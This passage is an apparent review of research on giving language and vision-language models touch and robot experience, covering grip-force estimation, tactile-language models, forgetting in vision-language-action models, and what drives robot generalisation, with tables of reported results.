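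GPT-4's estimates were often wrong. On average it overestimated mass by a factor of 2.5, and its estimates of stiffness were off by a factor of 6.5. Its estimates of the necessary force were closer, at about twice the researchers' figure, partly because it also assumed higher friction, which reduces the force needed. The researchers didn't measure friction but assumed a coefficient of 0.33 for every object, which may be too low for a rough raspberry.

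Overestimating the mass may even have helped by giving the robot a margin against slipping. With further training and a prompt to compare the object with lighter and heavier ones, GPT-3.5 overestimated mass by only a factor of 1.35, yet the robot succeeded slightly less often (75.0%). The extra grip force is fine for a sturdy object but could damage a delicate one.

The better estimates mattered more for unusual objects. GPT-4 gave an unusually large avocado the same mass as an ordinary one, and the robot lifted it in only 20% of attempts. With the improved GPT-3.5 estimate, it succeeded every time. Success with a wet sponge rose from 0% to 90%. The extra training used written comparisons of objects, so this improvement didn't come from touch either. But somebody had to tell the model that the sponge was wet, and a robot that picks up a carton labelled as a litre of milk needs to detect for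 itself whether the carton is nearly empty.

Xie and colleagues also used touch to correct the model. The gripper can estimate an object's stiffness as it closes by dividing the increase in force by the distance it has squeezed. When the researchers asked it to check fruit for ripeness, it pressed more lightly than it would to lift the fruit, and its ranking of avocados and tomatoes by firmness matched the researchers' ranking. A language model could then advise which to eat first.

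### Language models with a sense of touch

Tactile-language models let a language model use touch directly. *Octopi* (Yu, Lin and colleagues, 2024) used a GelSight sensor, a soft pad with a camera that films how the pad deforms as it presses on something. This turns touch into video, which existing vision networks can process with some extra training. The team recorded 408 videos of 74 everyday objects, and three people rated each for hardness, roughness and bumpiness. Octopi learned to describe the recordings and then answer questions about them.

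On objects left out of training, the larger version of Octopi judged hardness correctly 74% of the time and roughness and bumpiness 79% of the time, compared with a third for guessing. In a separate test, Octopi had to choose objects for practical purposes, such as breaking thin ice on a car. It chose correctly 67% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A version trained without first describing what it felt got only 39%. So information from touch wasn't enough by itself, and the model did much better when it put that information into words before choosing.

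When a robot used Octopi to pick the riper of two avocados, it was right in 63 of 100 comparisons, which is probably better than chance but not reliable. Octopi judged which avocado was softer from touch sensor readings, but its knowledge that ripe avocados are softer came from training on text, not from squeezing fruit.

The model hadn't done the squeezing for its training data either. People pressed and twisted the sensor against the objects by hand, partly to avoid damaging it, so the model learned from touch but not from its own actions.

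Its successor, Octopi-1.5, can look up similar recordings in a database (Yu, Lin and Soh, 2025, *Demonstrating the Octopi-1.5 Visual-Tactile-Language Model*). The researchers tested it with 41 samples from three unfamiliar items: a hairbrush's bristles, its handle and a microfibre cloth. Without the database, it identified 41% of the samples correctly, not much more than the third expected from guessing. With the database it got 73%. It got 95% after the researchers added examples of the items themselves, which meant the items were no longer unfamiliar. Finding the closest recording without a language model got 89%.

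More recent models do better. *Touch-R1* (2026) reports that its model averaged 65.5 on a benchmark of touch questions, compared with 28.0 for GPT-4o and 29.5 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The comparison favors Touch-R1 because it was trained for this kind of sensor, while the two general models presumably weren't and are now old. Touch-R1 was best at judging how much a surface protrudes (79.3) and worst at judging friction (61.2), which is what a robot most needs to learn from touch when it holds an egg.

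Other new models are designed to extract more information from each contact. *TacReasoner* (2026) includes questions about how sensations change over time, such as which stage of contact a gripper has reached. To create training data for *TouchThinker* (2026), the language model DeepSeek-V4 drafted questions and answers from labels and descriptions of how objects feel, and people checked the drafts. This may be an efficient way to teach the model to connect sensations to words, but much of what it learns about what those sensations mean still comes from text.

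### Robots with touch

A model can describe an object's texture accurately without being able to handle it. *TactEx* (2026) presents a robot that estimates and explains the hardness of objects and the ripeness of fruit. It notes that most work on touch in VLAs focuses more on action than on reasoning about objects' properties. *VLA-Touch* (2025) tries to do both. One part of the system puts what the robot feels into words for a planner, and another uses the touch signals to adjust the robot's movements.

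Whether touch improves those movements is easier to test, since researchers can remove the sensor's input and train the robot again. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *SimpleTouch*, did this with π0.5, a successor to the π0 model. They added a network for touch and trained the system on 50 demonstrations of each task. In simulation, with 100 attempts at each task, the success rates were:

| Task | Without touch | With touch |
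|---|---|---|
| Pulling out a key | 36% | 62% |
| Placing a bottle | 31% | 50% |
| Inserting a part into a hole | 25% | 85% |
| Inserting a tube | 64% | 100% |
| Average | 39.0% | 74.3% |

On a real robot, with 20 attempts at each of four tasks, π0.5 succeeded 37.5% of the time on average, and the system with touch succeeded 71.3% of the time. Touch raised success at wiping a board from 45% to 85%, and at picking up crisps from 55% to 70%. Success at inserting a USB plug rose from 10%, but only to 30%. The effect of touch is harder to isolate here than in simulation, because the system with touch also had an extra network and had learned to predict what it would feel next. In simulation, that prediction accounted for 5.5 percentage points of its average success rate.

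Adding touch doesn't always help. Yang and colleagues also tested two other ways of giving a VLA touch. They averaged 41.8% and 45.2% over six simulated tasks, slightly below the 46.3% of π0.5 without touch. Both did better than π0.5 at the two insertion tasks, but worse at pulling out the key, placing the bottle and lifting a can. The original VLM never learned from touch, so adding touch signals can disrupt skills it already has.

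*ForeTac-VLA* (2026) found something similar with 80 attempts per version. Success rose from 58.75% without touch to 68.75% when the researchers simply added touch data to the model's other input. That difference is only eight successes and could be luck. Success reached 80% with a design that let the network relate touch to images and text.

*τ* (2026) reports that its full robot system generalised to unseen objects and scenes. Without the touch module, the robot still grasped and picked up objects every time, but it became much worse at lining up parts and pressing a stamp. If this pattern holds for handovers, a robot may be able to pick up a glass of water by sight but still need touch to detect when the woman has taken the weight and it is time to let go.

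These ablations show that touch helps a robot act while it is receiving the sensor's signals. Success at inserting a tube doesn't test whether handling things has taught the robot a lasting concept of fragility. If it has, the robot should be better at recognising fragile objects in photographs, or at answering questions about them, even after someone disconnects its touch sensor.

A robot can also learn to use the right force without a concept of fragility. *FORTH* (2026) describes a line of work in which robots are rewarded for completing a task and settle on whatever grip force works. If a robot has only handled plastic cups, its training may not have required it to represent how they differ from wine glasses.

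### Three meanings of effort

Robotics papers often use the word *effort* for quantities that have little to do with how hard an action is for a person, such as how tiring or painful it is. It can mean the force a robot applies to an object, as when it grips an egg with 1.2 newtons. It can also mean the load on the robot's own motors or the energy they use. The "joint effort" readings in the "I Spy" experiment measured motor load, which the robot could use to infer that a bottle was half full.

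Weight, fragility and effort don't always change together, even in a simple reach. Suppose the woman holds a 400 g glass of water 60 cm from her shoulder. The glass produces a turning force of about 2.4 newton-metres at the joint. If her arm weighs 3 kg and its weight acts 30 cm from the shoulder, the arm adds about 8.8 newton-metres. Most of the load on her shoulder would remain if her hand were empty, so a robot that had learned only how much glasses weigh would badly underestimate it. If she bends her elbow and brings the glass close, the load falls a lot, though the force needed to grip the glass stays the same.

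Even with an accurate estimate of the load, a robot couldn't infer how much a reach hurts the person making it. A sore shoulder may hurt at one angle and not at another, whatever the hand is holding. A robot that can lock its joints could also hold a glass out all day without getting tired, while most people would want to put it down within minutes.

Learning about force and motor load could still help a robot judge how much effort an action takes a person. Heavy things are usually harder for people to lift, and weighing a bottle gives a robot information that a photograph may not show. The robot could combine this with what it learns from how the person moves or what she tells it. But the touch experiments described here measured words, grips and completed tasks. None tested whether practice with forces or motor loads made a system better at judging how much effort a task takes a person.

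The ideal experiment with two copies of a model could test this directly if only one copy practised lifting and gripping. Researchers would ask both copies which of two everyday tasks particular people would find harder, then compare the answers with what those people reported after doing the tasks. In some of the questions, the heavier object should be the easier one to handle. For someone with weak hands, for example, a heavy mug with a large handle may be easier to hold than a light, smooth glass.

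## What embodied training does to a language model's knowledge

Several teams have run simpler versions of this experiment. They trained a model on the experience of simulated agents or real robots, then tested it with questions in words rather than physical tasks. Some models became better at reasoning about everyday situations, but others could no longer answer simple questions about a photograph.

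### Lessons from a simulated house

Xiang, Tao and colleagues reported the clearest early success in *Language Models Meet World Models* (2023). They used VirtualHome, a simulator in which agents walk around a house and do things like grab an apple or switch on a TV.

The researchers collected experience in two ways. For activities such as setting the table, a search program tried sequences of actions until one worked. It gained 2 points for each part of the goal it achieved, such as getting a plate onto the table, and lost 0.1 points at every step, which discouraged pointless actions. The researchers also had agents wander and act at random while the simulator tracked where every object went.

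They then turned these records into text exercises. A language model had to write a plan for an activity, name the activity from a plan, count the objects in a place, or list the rooms an object had passed through. In one story, Tom carries a plate from the kitchen to the living room, where Mary picks it up and takes it to the bedroom.

The team trained four language models with 1.3 to 13 billion parameters on these exercises. Further training on a narrow set of tasks can make a model much worse at what it could do before, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. To limit it, Xiang and colleagues used a penalty called elastic weight consolidation. Training minimises the error on the new exercises, $L_{new}$, plus a cost for changing the model's weights:

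$$L(\theta) = L_{new}(\theta) + \lambda \sum_i F_i (\theta_i - \theta_i^*)^2$$

Here $\theta_i$ is one of the weights, $\theta_i^*$ is its value before the new training, and $F_i$ estimates how much that weight matters for predicting ordinary text. The constant $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Changing an important weight adds a larger penalty than changing an unimportant one by the same amount. The researchers combined this with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights alone and learns a compact correction to add to them. GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, initially scored 77.78% at naming an object that belongs with a chore. The new training lowered that score to 51.34% without these safeguards and raised it to 85.44% with them.

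Scores rose by an average of 64.28% across 18 tasks. This is a relative gain, so a rise from 20% to 30% counts as 50%. GPT-J gained about 16 points on average on tests scored out of 100, and its counting accuracy rose from 30.41% to 67.01%. It became only slightly worse at predicting general text. Its perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens it chooses between at each step, rose from 3.443 to 3.537.

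The gains were uneven, as these scores show. ChatGPT, which had none of this training, is included for comparison:

| Test | GPT-J before | GPT-J after | LLaMA-13B before | LLaMA-13B after | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting objects in a place | 30.41 | 67.01 | 29.38 | 79.38 | 66.49 |
| Tracking an object's path | 33.86 | 98.67 | 38.82 | 96.99 | 59.53 |
| Naming an object that belongs with a chore | 77.78 | 85.44 | 81.99 | 86.59 | 83.91 |
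| Naming an object that doesn't belong | 35.19 | 39.51 | 43.21 | 30.25 | 87.65 |
| Inferring an activity from its result | 69.08 | 74.43 | 74.05 | 68.32 | 83.59 |

To check for shallow learning, the team asked the models to identify objects unrelated to an activity. A model that has only learned which words go together can link a coffee maker with making coffee, but may give the same answer when asked for an unrelated object. LLaMA-13B got better at identifying related objects and worse at identifying unrelated ones, which suggests that it had partly learned word associations. The other 13-billion-parameter model, OPT-13B, showed the same pattern more weakly.

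The skills also depended heavily on their own training exercises. When Xiang and colleagues trained the smallest model on all four, its score for tracking objects rose from 30.80 to 85.91. When they left out the tracking exercise, it scored 29.90, even though it had practised counting and planning in the same house. Without the planning exercise, it planned worse than before any training. Counting was an exception, and improved slightly more without its own exercise. If the model had learned something general about how objects behave, the other exercises should have helped more.

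The training transferred partly to bAbI, an older collection of short stories with questions. GPT-J's score for listing what a character is holding rose from 34.74% to 84.99%. But bAbI stories, in which people pick things up and walk between rooms, are much like the training exercises. GPT-J's score fell from 40.48% to 26.08% on questions that require combining two facts.

Whether this was embodied training is also debatable. The language models were trained on descriptions of actions that a search program or a random process had chosen, so they were more like the kittens that rode along than the ones that walked. They didn't receive any sensations either. When an agent in VirtualHome squeezes something, for example, the text records only the squeeze, not how hard it was or whether the object gave way. The study therefore provides very little evidence about whether a model can learn about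 weight, fragility or effort from a body.

A simple program could write stories about Tom, Mary and a plate without simulating a house. Xiang and colleagues didn't train a model on such stories for comparison, so the gains in counting and tracking may just come from practice at following a story. The simulator probably mattered more for planning, because it checked that the plans worked. Human judges thought 62.4% of the plans GPT-J wrote after training would succeed, compared with 24.0% of those it wrote before.

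The most similar later results also come from fairly small models, such as the 7-billion-parameter model in EmboMatrix, so they don't show how much a stronger model would gain. In 2023, ChatGPT was already about as good at counting as GPT-J was after its embodied training, and a current model probably has little left to learn from stories this simple.

### What robot movements overwrite

Training a VLM to control a robot often makes it much worse at answering questions. *Actions as Language* (Hancock, Wu and colleagues, 2025) attributes this to a mismatch between the robot data and the VLM's original training data. Many VLAs represent movements with the tokens the VLM is least likely to use, so the new data trains it to write strings it would almost never have produced. Engineers then usually let training change all the weights, because a model has difficulty learning such unfamiliar output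 through small corrections.

Robot recordings are also narrow. They show a gripper moving objects around a table or kitchen, and contain few charts or road signs. If a model is trained only on these recordings, losing the ability to read charts doesn't increase its training loss, so training can overwrite the weights that ability depends on.

Hancock and colleagues compared VLAs with the VLMs they were built from. OpenVLA's developers built it from a VLM called Prismatic and trained it in the usual way. Hancock's team built its own model, VLM2VLA, from Google's Gemma 3 using a gentler training method.

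 Their scores were:

| Test | Prismatic | OpenVLA | Gemma 3 | VLM2VLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University-level questions with images | 35.0 | 26.3 | 46.0 | 42.7 |
| Reading text in photographs | 42.5 | 0 | 68.9 | 64.9 |
| Science diagrams | 54.6 | 0 | 78.5 | 74.0 |
| Charts | 16.7 | 0 | 55.1 | 58.3 |
| Everyday scenes | 30.8 | 0 | 50.6 | 43.3 |

A score near zero doesn't necessarily mean that a model has lost its knowledge. *TwinBrainVLA* (Yu, Lian and colleagues, 2026) tested the VLM Qwen3-VL on POPE, which asks whether an object is in a picture. Its score fell from 88.87% to 0.04% after training on robot data alone. But guessing would get about half of these yes-or-no questions right, so a score near zero suggests that the model had stopped giving usable answers, perhaps because it had learned to output movements whatever the question.

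In *Don't Blind Your VLA*, Kachaev, Kolosov and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by letting the model answer with a simulated robot arm. The robot had to put a carrot, which it could grasp reliably, on the board that showed a particular shape, colour or symbol. OpenVLA did much worse than Prismatic in nearly every category, especially traffic signs, arrows, public information signs and weather icons. Only its knowledge of colour held up. The researchers think this is because colour is useful for controlling a robot and common in robot data.

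Prismatic answered in words about still images of the same scenes, so the comparison isn't perfect, but the change of format doesn't easily explain why the model kept its knowledge of colours but not of arrows. If training preserves the knowledge a robot uses, practice with delicate objects might preserve or even improve what a model knows about fragility, but the carrot test didn't cover this.

The team also asked the models whether they could see a cup, a bottle or a knife, and compared their internal states for the three words. The states formed separate clusters in Prismatic but overlapped heavily in OpenVLA. This result is less encouraging, because cups and bottles are the sort of things robots handle, and the concept claim would lead us to expect sharper distinctions after robot training. However, the evidence is a two-dimensional plot of much more complicated states, so OpenVLA may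 still distinguish the objects in ways the plot doesn't show.

Some forgetting is also easy to reverse. *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) reports that when VLAs learned new robot tasks, their performance on earlier ones could drop sharply, but a little retraining often restored it quickly. The same may be true of answering questions about images, though the paper tested robot tasks. Whether a robot has lost the ability to read a pill box or just can't use it, it can't read one for the woman with the sore shoulder until someone restores the ability.

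### Four ways to limit the damage

**Describing movements in words.** Hancock and colleagues used Google's Gemini to relabel robot recordings in ordinary language. The label for each step described the subtask and gave a rough direction and the exact distances to move. The team then trained Gemma 3 on these labels with LoRA. The resulting model, VLM2VLA, writes out the actual distances, whereas RT-2 used numbers as codes. It kept over 85% of Gemma 3's performance on the question tests.

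LoRA is probably the main reason the model kept its knowledge. When the researchers replaced the digits with rare tokens but still used LoRA, the model kept about as much. The words seem to have mattered more for using that knowledge than for keeping it. When the task was to pick up the item above a picture of the Pokémon character Ash Ketchum, VLM2VLA succeeded in 60% of attempts, compared with 30% for the version with rare tokens. But VLM2VLA typically took 6.1 seconds to generate each set of movements, which is far too slow to react when an object slips.

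**Mixing in other data.** RT-2's developers kept some web data in the robot training to keep the model practising its earlier skills. This doesn't always preserve those skills. Yu and colleagues trained a model on equal amounts of robot data and general questions about images, and its scores still fell steeply. π0.5 also had mixed training, but in Hancock and colleagues' tests it scored only 10.0 for reading text in photographs and 2.7 for everyday scenes. MolmoAct, another VLA with mixed training, scored 57.5 and 8.6.

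Mixing worked better in *Towards Spatial Trace with Reasoning in Vision-Language Models for Robotics* (2025), whose model matched or slightly outperformed the original VLM on general tests. That model learned to trace paths through a scene, which a separate motion planner could turn into movements. This task is closer to what a VLM already does, so we would expect less forgetting if Hancock and colleagues' explanation is right. *Igniting VLMs toward the Embodied Space* (2025) describes a gradual version of mixing, in which the model learns coarse movements alongside questions about scenes before it learns precise control.

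Engineers can also freeze the VLM, so that training changes only the network that produces movements. The VLM then keeps what it knew but can't adapt to the robot. In *ChatVLA-2*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2025) therefore trained the whole model on mixed data before freezing the VLM. Their robot had to read a handwritten sum on a whiteboard and pick up the card with the answer. It succeeded in 43 of 52 attempts with sums that weren't in its training data.

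After the mixed training alone, the model could read and solve most of the new sums, but the robot often didn't act on the answers and succeeded only 12 times. Mixed training wasn't enough to preserve the knowledge either. ChatVLA-2 also sends each input through two of eight sub-networks, and models without this design could hardly read the new sums after the same training. Zhou and colleagues concede that even this design didn't keep all of the VLM's knowledge, and they consider it inevitable that many abilities disappear during training on robot data.

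Yu and colleagues avoid this by using two copies of the VLM. One stays frozen, while the other learns to control the robot and can draw on the frozen copy's internal states. In four simulated tasks, this raised the average success rate of a 3-billion-parameter model from 52.5% to 58.4%. A single 7-billion-parameter model managed only 44.8%, so the benefit probably didn't come just from the extra size. The frozen copy forgets nothing, but it can't learn anything from the robot either. (*MAPS* (2025) describes less drastic methods, such as freezing only the part of the model that processes images.)

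**Merging weights.** Aissi, Sigaud and colleagues (2026), in *Bring Back Language to Actions*, start with a VLA that has already forgotten things and combine its weights with those of the original VLM. Simply averaging the two sets of weights left the robot unable to complete any of the tasks. Instead, the researchers split the difference between the VLA's weights and the VLM's into many components and chose how much of each to keep. For each layer of the network,

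$$W_{merged} = W_{VLM} + \sum_k \alpha_k \sigma_k u_k v_k^\top$$

Each term $\sigma_k u_k v_k^\top$ is one component of the change that robot training made, and $\alpha_k$ is a number between 0 and 1. If every $\alpha_k$ is 0, the layer is the same as in the original VLM. If every $\alpha_k$ is 1, it is the same as in the VLA. The researchers adjusted these numbers so that the merged model would describe images like the VLM and move like the VLA. With π0.5 and PaliGemma, the VLM it came from, the scores were:

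| Test | PaliGemma | π0.5 | Merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| General questions about images | 53.8 | 8.2 | 48.7 |
| Questions about the state of objects | 44.4 | 8.8 | 32.3 |
| Questions about spatial relations | 21.7 | 0 | 17.3 |
| Questions about objects' attributes | 32.4 | 0 | 19.5 |
| Simulated robot tasks (average) | 0 | 91.3 | 90.2 |

Merging restored much of what the VLA had lost and hardly affected its control of the robot. But Aissi and colleagues tested merging only in simulation and only on models with 3 to 4 billion parameters.

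### Does the model ever end up knowing more?

None of these methods clearly leaves a model knowing more than it did before robot training. The merged model could both handle objects and answer questions about them, but on questions about objects in robot settings it did worse than PaliGemma, which had never controlled a robot. This isn't a fair test of whether π0.5 had learned anything new, though, because Aissi and colleagues chose the merged weights partly to make the merged model's language resemble PaliGemma's.

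A few of VLM2VLA's scores did rise, including its score for charts. Learning movements such as putting a carrot somewhere in a toy kitchen is unlikely to teach a model to read charts, and the version with rare tokens, which learned from the same movements, fell from 55.1 to 41.8 on charts. If the improvement wasn't luck, it probably came from describing the movements and their distances in words, not from the movements themselves.

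Robot data may be more useful to a VLM when it is turned into questions, much like Xiang and colleagues' text exercises. *RoboReason* (2026) generates questions about space and time from recordings of robots handling objects. Training on these questions improved small VLMs' scores on several tests of spatial and robotics reasoning, but no training method improved every score, and some scores fell.

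A model can improve in this way without a robot. *MultihopSpatial* (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter VLM on spatial questions, without any robot movements, and the model improved on all five spatial tests from other sources. The paper also reports that the improved VLM was a better starting point for a VLA. To find out whether robot recordings add anything, researchers could train one model on questions about robot recordings and another on the same kinds of questions about videos of people doing the same tasks, then compare the two.

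There is less evidence about social reasoning. In the closest test by Xiang and colleagues, models had to infer what someone was doing from the state of the room. GPT-J improved and LLaMA-13B got worse. *Unified Embodied VLM Reasoning with Robotic Action via Autoregressive Discretized Pre-training* (2025) includes questions about human intent in its benchmark, but its training combines general questions about images, questions about robot scenes and movement data. Even a large improvement on the intent questions wouldn't show whether the movement data had helped. Movement data such as recordings of a robot moving carrots also contains little information about people.

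## What makes robots generalise

Practice at moving carrots may help a robot work in a kitchen it has never seen, even if that practice doesn't improve the model's answers to questions. The generalisation claim is about how well the robot performs in that kitchen, so the evidence has to come from robots and simulated agents carrying out tasks. The robot's success could come from recordings made in many other kitchens, or from what its VLM had already learned about kitchens from the web.

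### Seeing the room from inside

*Environmental drivers of systematicity and generalisation in a situated agent* (Hill, Lampinen and colleagues, 2019) tested whether an agent's point of view affects how well it handles new instructions. The researchers trained simulated agents by trial and error to follow instructions such as "lift a pencil" or "put the picture frame on the bed". Each agent practised lifting ten objects, but practised putting only three of them on the bed. The researchers then told it to put the other seven there. It had learned what *put* meant and could tell the objects apart, but it had never had to combine the two for these seven.

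The agents did this in three simulated worlds. In a grid of 81 squares, which they saw whole from above, they carried out 40% of the new instructions. When they saw only the 25 squares around them, in a view that moved with them, they carried out 60%. In a three-dimensional room seen in first person, they carried out 63%.

A view centred on the agent probably helps because it leaves less to learn. In the fixed view from above, a bed looks different to the network in each part of the grid. In the agent-centred view, a bed one step ahead always appears in the same part of the image, so what the agent learns in one corner of the room applies in the others. With this moving view, the agent did worse on the training task (93% correct, compared with 99% for the fixed view) but better on new instructions.

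This is good evidence that a first-person view helps, but it doesn't show that acting helps, because all the agents acted and received the consequences. Only what they saw varied, and a camera on a person's head would provide a similar view. The comparison was also small, with five agents in each world. Their results varied a lot, and the benefit of the moving view was only just statistically significant.

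Variety seems to have mattered at least as much. In the three-dimensional room, agents that had practised with a larger set of objects followed over 90% of new "put" instructions. Hill and colleagues also taught agents to find something that was "not a box", then tested them with new words after "not". Agents trained on six words got 40% of the new ones right, worse than chance, because they tended to go to the object they should have avoided. Agents trained on 40 words got 60% right, and those trained on 100 words got 78%. An agent with a body in a sparse room would get little of this variety.

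### More homes and more robots

Real robots show a similar pattern. In April 2025 the company Physical Intelligence reported that robots running its π0.5 model could tidy kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in the training data. The robots did better as the company added recordings from more homes to the training data. With about 100 homes, the model did about as well as a version that had also been trained on the test homes.

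The company also removed one kind of training data at a time. π0.5 did clearly worse at the household tasks without recordings of simpler arms working in other homes, or without recordings of other kinds of robot in laboratories. Removing the web data made no reliable difference to those tasks, but it made the robot worse at picking out unfamiliar kinds of object by name. It seems that the robot data helped π0.5 work in new places and the web data helped it understand new words.

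Physical Intelligence ran these tests on its own robot, so independent confirmation would be useful. The result also doesn't separate the effect of the movement data from the effect of the images. Recordings from 100 homes contain both the commands that moved the robot's arms and its camera images of each home's cupboards, lighting and clutter. To separate the two effects, the company would have to train another version on videos filmed by people in the same number of homes, with robot recordings from only a few.

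### A robot that has to know its emojis

Household tasks require a robot both to move well and to know what things are. *How Do VLAs Effectively Inherit from VLMs?* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test called GrinningFace that separates the two. A robot arm has to pick up a cube and place it on one of three cards, each printed with an emoji, according to a description such as "grinning face". Emojis are common on the web, but fewer than 5% of the emoji concepts appeared in the instructions that came with the robot data. If the robot puts the cube on the right card, its knowledge of the emoji almost certainly came from the VLM.

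The researchers counted how often the robot placed the cube on any card (execution) and how often it then chose the right one (recognition). Overall success is the product of the two:

$$\text{success} = \text{execution} \times \text{recognition}$$

They used 100 emojis for the final stage of training and kept another 100 for testing. Before any robot training, the VLM could describe the test emojis well enough to tell the right one from two others 89% of the time. They then trained it on 913,000 recordings of various robots, and then on 500 recordings of the emoji task.

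The robot learned the movement quickly but did badly at recognising new emojis. Zhang and colleagues confirmed this with a real arm, which only had to reach for the right card and close its gripper. They tried each training method 30 times:

| Training method | Reached a card | Chose the right card |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary robot training | 30 of 30 | 11 of 30 |
| No broad robot training, only the emoji task | 28 of 30 | 20 of 28 |
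| Robot training mixed with naming emojis on a table | 30 of 30 | 26 of 30 |
| Movements written as 256 numbered steps | 30 of 30 | 10 of 30 |
| Also predicting a compressed code for the movement | 30 of 30 | 24 of 30 |

Guessing would choose the right card 10 times in 30. So after ordinary training, the arm reached a card every time but chose the right one about as often as a robot with no knowledge of emojis would. This is the forgetting described earlier, or at least a failure to use the VLM's knowledge, but here it appeared in the robot's actions.

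Skipping the broad robot training preserved much more of the knowledge but slowed learning. In simulation, a VLM without this training needed about 20,000 training steps to learn to pick up and place a cube, compared with 2,000 to 5,000 for a model with it. The gap would presumably be wider for a harder movement. The VLM's attention was also fairly diffuse, but after broad robot training it focused on the gripper, the cube and the cards.

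Mixing emoji naming into the training worked best, but it gave the model practice at exactly what the test required. Naming emojis printed on cards in the robot's surroundings helped, while naming ordinary emoji images did not. Nobody can write such exercises for everything a person might mention to a robot.

Zhang and colleagues also varied the robot data. Training on a single collection that used the same type of arm as the task and a similar camera angle worked better than training on a large mixture without that collection. Training on both worked best. So similarity to the task mattered more than variety, but variety still helped, even when much of the added data came from unrelated robots and places.

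### Whether a better VLM makes a better robot

In *VLM4VLA*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether VLMs that answer questions better also control robots better, as we might expect if web knowledge helps robots. They turned 24 VLMs into robot policies in the same way, using some as released and others with extra training. They added a small network to each one to produce movements, which increased its size by less than 1%, and then trained the whole model on robot recordings.

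They tested the policies in three simulators. In Calvin, a policy trained in three versions of a scene has to carry out five instructions in a row in a fourth, and its score is the average number completed. In SimplerEnv, a policy trained on recordings of a real robot does four tasks in simulation, such as picking up a carrot. From the third, LIBERO, the team took the ten longest tasks. These are some of the results:

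| VLM | Parameters | Calvin (out of 5) | SimplerEnv | LIBERO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KosMos-2 | 1.7 billion | 3.10 | 60.4% | 55.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 2.1 billion | 4.14 | 49.0% | 55.8% |
| PaliGemma | 2.9 billion | 3.51 | 55.3% | 44.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 8.3 billion | 4.06 | 46.8% | 45.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 31.1 billion | 4.08 | 44.8% | 46.8% |

Starting from a VLM helped a lot. When Qwen2.5-VL-7B started from random weights and was trained only on the robot recordings, its Calvin score fell from 4.06 to 1.77 and its SimplerEnv score from 46.8% to 18.2%. PaliGemma's scores fell by even more. We can't tell from this which part of the web training mattered, because a network with random weights has to learn to see edges and objects as well as learn what a carrot is, and it had only a modest number of recordings to learn from.

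Beyond that, a generally better VLM didn't reliably make a better robot. Across the nine released models, general ability had a correlation of 0.84 with the Calvin score, but −0.36 with SimplerEnv and −0.19 with LIBERO. With only nine models, neither negative correlation is distinguishable from zero. The 0.84 is also rough, because three of the models had results on only a few of the general tests and the researchers lowered their scores to compensate. On SimplerEnv, the best and worst models differed by 15 successes out of 96 attempts, so noise could hide a moderate relationship. Still, the smallest model came first in one simulator and last in another, which we would not expect if the robot mainly lacked general knowledge.

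Zhang and colleagues then gave two Qwen models seven kinds of extra training that sound more relevant, including pointing to places in an image, judging distances, answering questions about robot recordings and predicting depth. The Calvin score was slightly lower after each kind. Training on questions drawn from 176,000 robot recordings raised one model's score on similar questions by 60%, but its Calvin score fell from 3.86 to 3.76. The losses were small and the team tested only in Calvin, so the results are better evidence that the extra training didn't help than that it did harm.

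Another of their experiments is more encouraging for the generalisation claim. It tested the vision encoder, the part of a VLM that turns an image into numbers the rest of the model can use. When the researchers froze Qwen3-VL-4B's encoder during robot training, the model's SimplerEnv score fell from 56.3% to 27.6%. They then tried training the VLM to predict a real robot's movements before robot training. The policy scored 45.7% if the encoder could change during this earlier step, even though they froze it afterwards, and 28.0% if it couldn't.

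Training on recordings of movement therefore improved the model's vision in a way that web images hadn't, perhaps because gripping a carrot takes more precision than describing one. But the extra step used the same collection of recordings as the robot training that followed, so it let the encoder learn from data it would otherwise have missed while frozen. This doesn't show whether what the encoder learned would carry over to another robot or room. When the encoder could change throughout, the extra step raised the score by only 3.1 points, or three more successes in 96 attempts.

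### Training a model to reason about movement

In *RoboAlign*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2026), a team based mainly at the Korean university KAIST, built policies from several models that other developers had trained to reason about robots and physical scenes. In LIBERO, these policies did no better than one built from the original VLM, and often did worse. RoboBrain 2.0 had the best reasoning scores of the models they compared but produced the worst policy.

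Yet Kim, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Robot-R1*, had found that training a VLM to reason about movement raised a real arm's success rate from 16.67% to 23.96%. They started with Qwen2.5-VL-7B and wrote about 7,500 multiple-choice questions from recordings of a simulated arm doing five tasks. The main question was where the gripper should go next, and others were about its current position and the direction it had to move. The model reasoned in words before answering, and they used reinforcement learning to reward correct answers. They then attached a new network to produce movements and trained it on recordings of the real tasks.

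The gain on the real arm is weak evidence because it could easily be luck. The arm made 24 attempts at each of four pick-and-place tasks, and its total rose from 16 successes in 96 attempts to 23. Successes rose from none to seven on one task, stayed at six on another, rose from five to six on the third and fell from five to four on the fourth. In LIBERO, with 2,000 attempts, the average success rate rose from 69.0% to 71.8%.

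Even the larger test's results call for some caution. The same team used the same VLM and a very similar method in both studies, but the model's LIBERO score before any extra training was 69.0% in one and 73.9% in the other. For one group of ten tasks, the starting scores were 61.6% and 42.4%. Small changes in set-up can evidently affect scores more than the training under study.

*RoboAlign* has larger effects and more useful comparisons. Kim and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-VL-7B different kinds of extra training, then froze it and trained only the network that produced movements:

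| Extra training | LIBERO average | Calvin (out of 5) | All five Calvin tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.9% | 2.16 | 18.1% |
| Questions answered in words | 79.6% | 2.32 | 15.3% |
| Copying movement commands | 81.5% | 1.26 | 3.2% |
| Both | 78.7% | 1.89 | 12.2% |
| Both, then reinforcement learning | 86.8% | 2.57 | 22.2% |

The model that only copied movement commands had the most purely bodily training, and it did much worse than the others in Calvin. The commands came from a different robot, and the researchers suspect that learning them made the model forget general knowledge it needed in a new scene. The same model did well in LIBERO, so movement data don't always hurt performance.

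The last step made the difference. The model reasoned in words, then wrote a short string of movement tokens, and the researchers compared this string with the one in the recording. Its accuracy reward was

$$r_a = \frac{k}{m}$$

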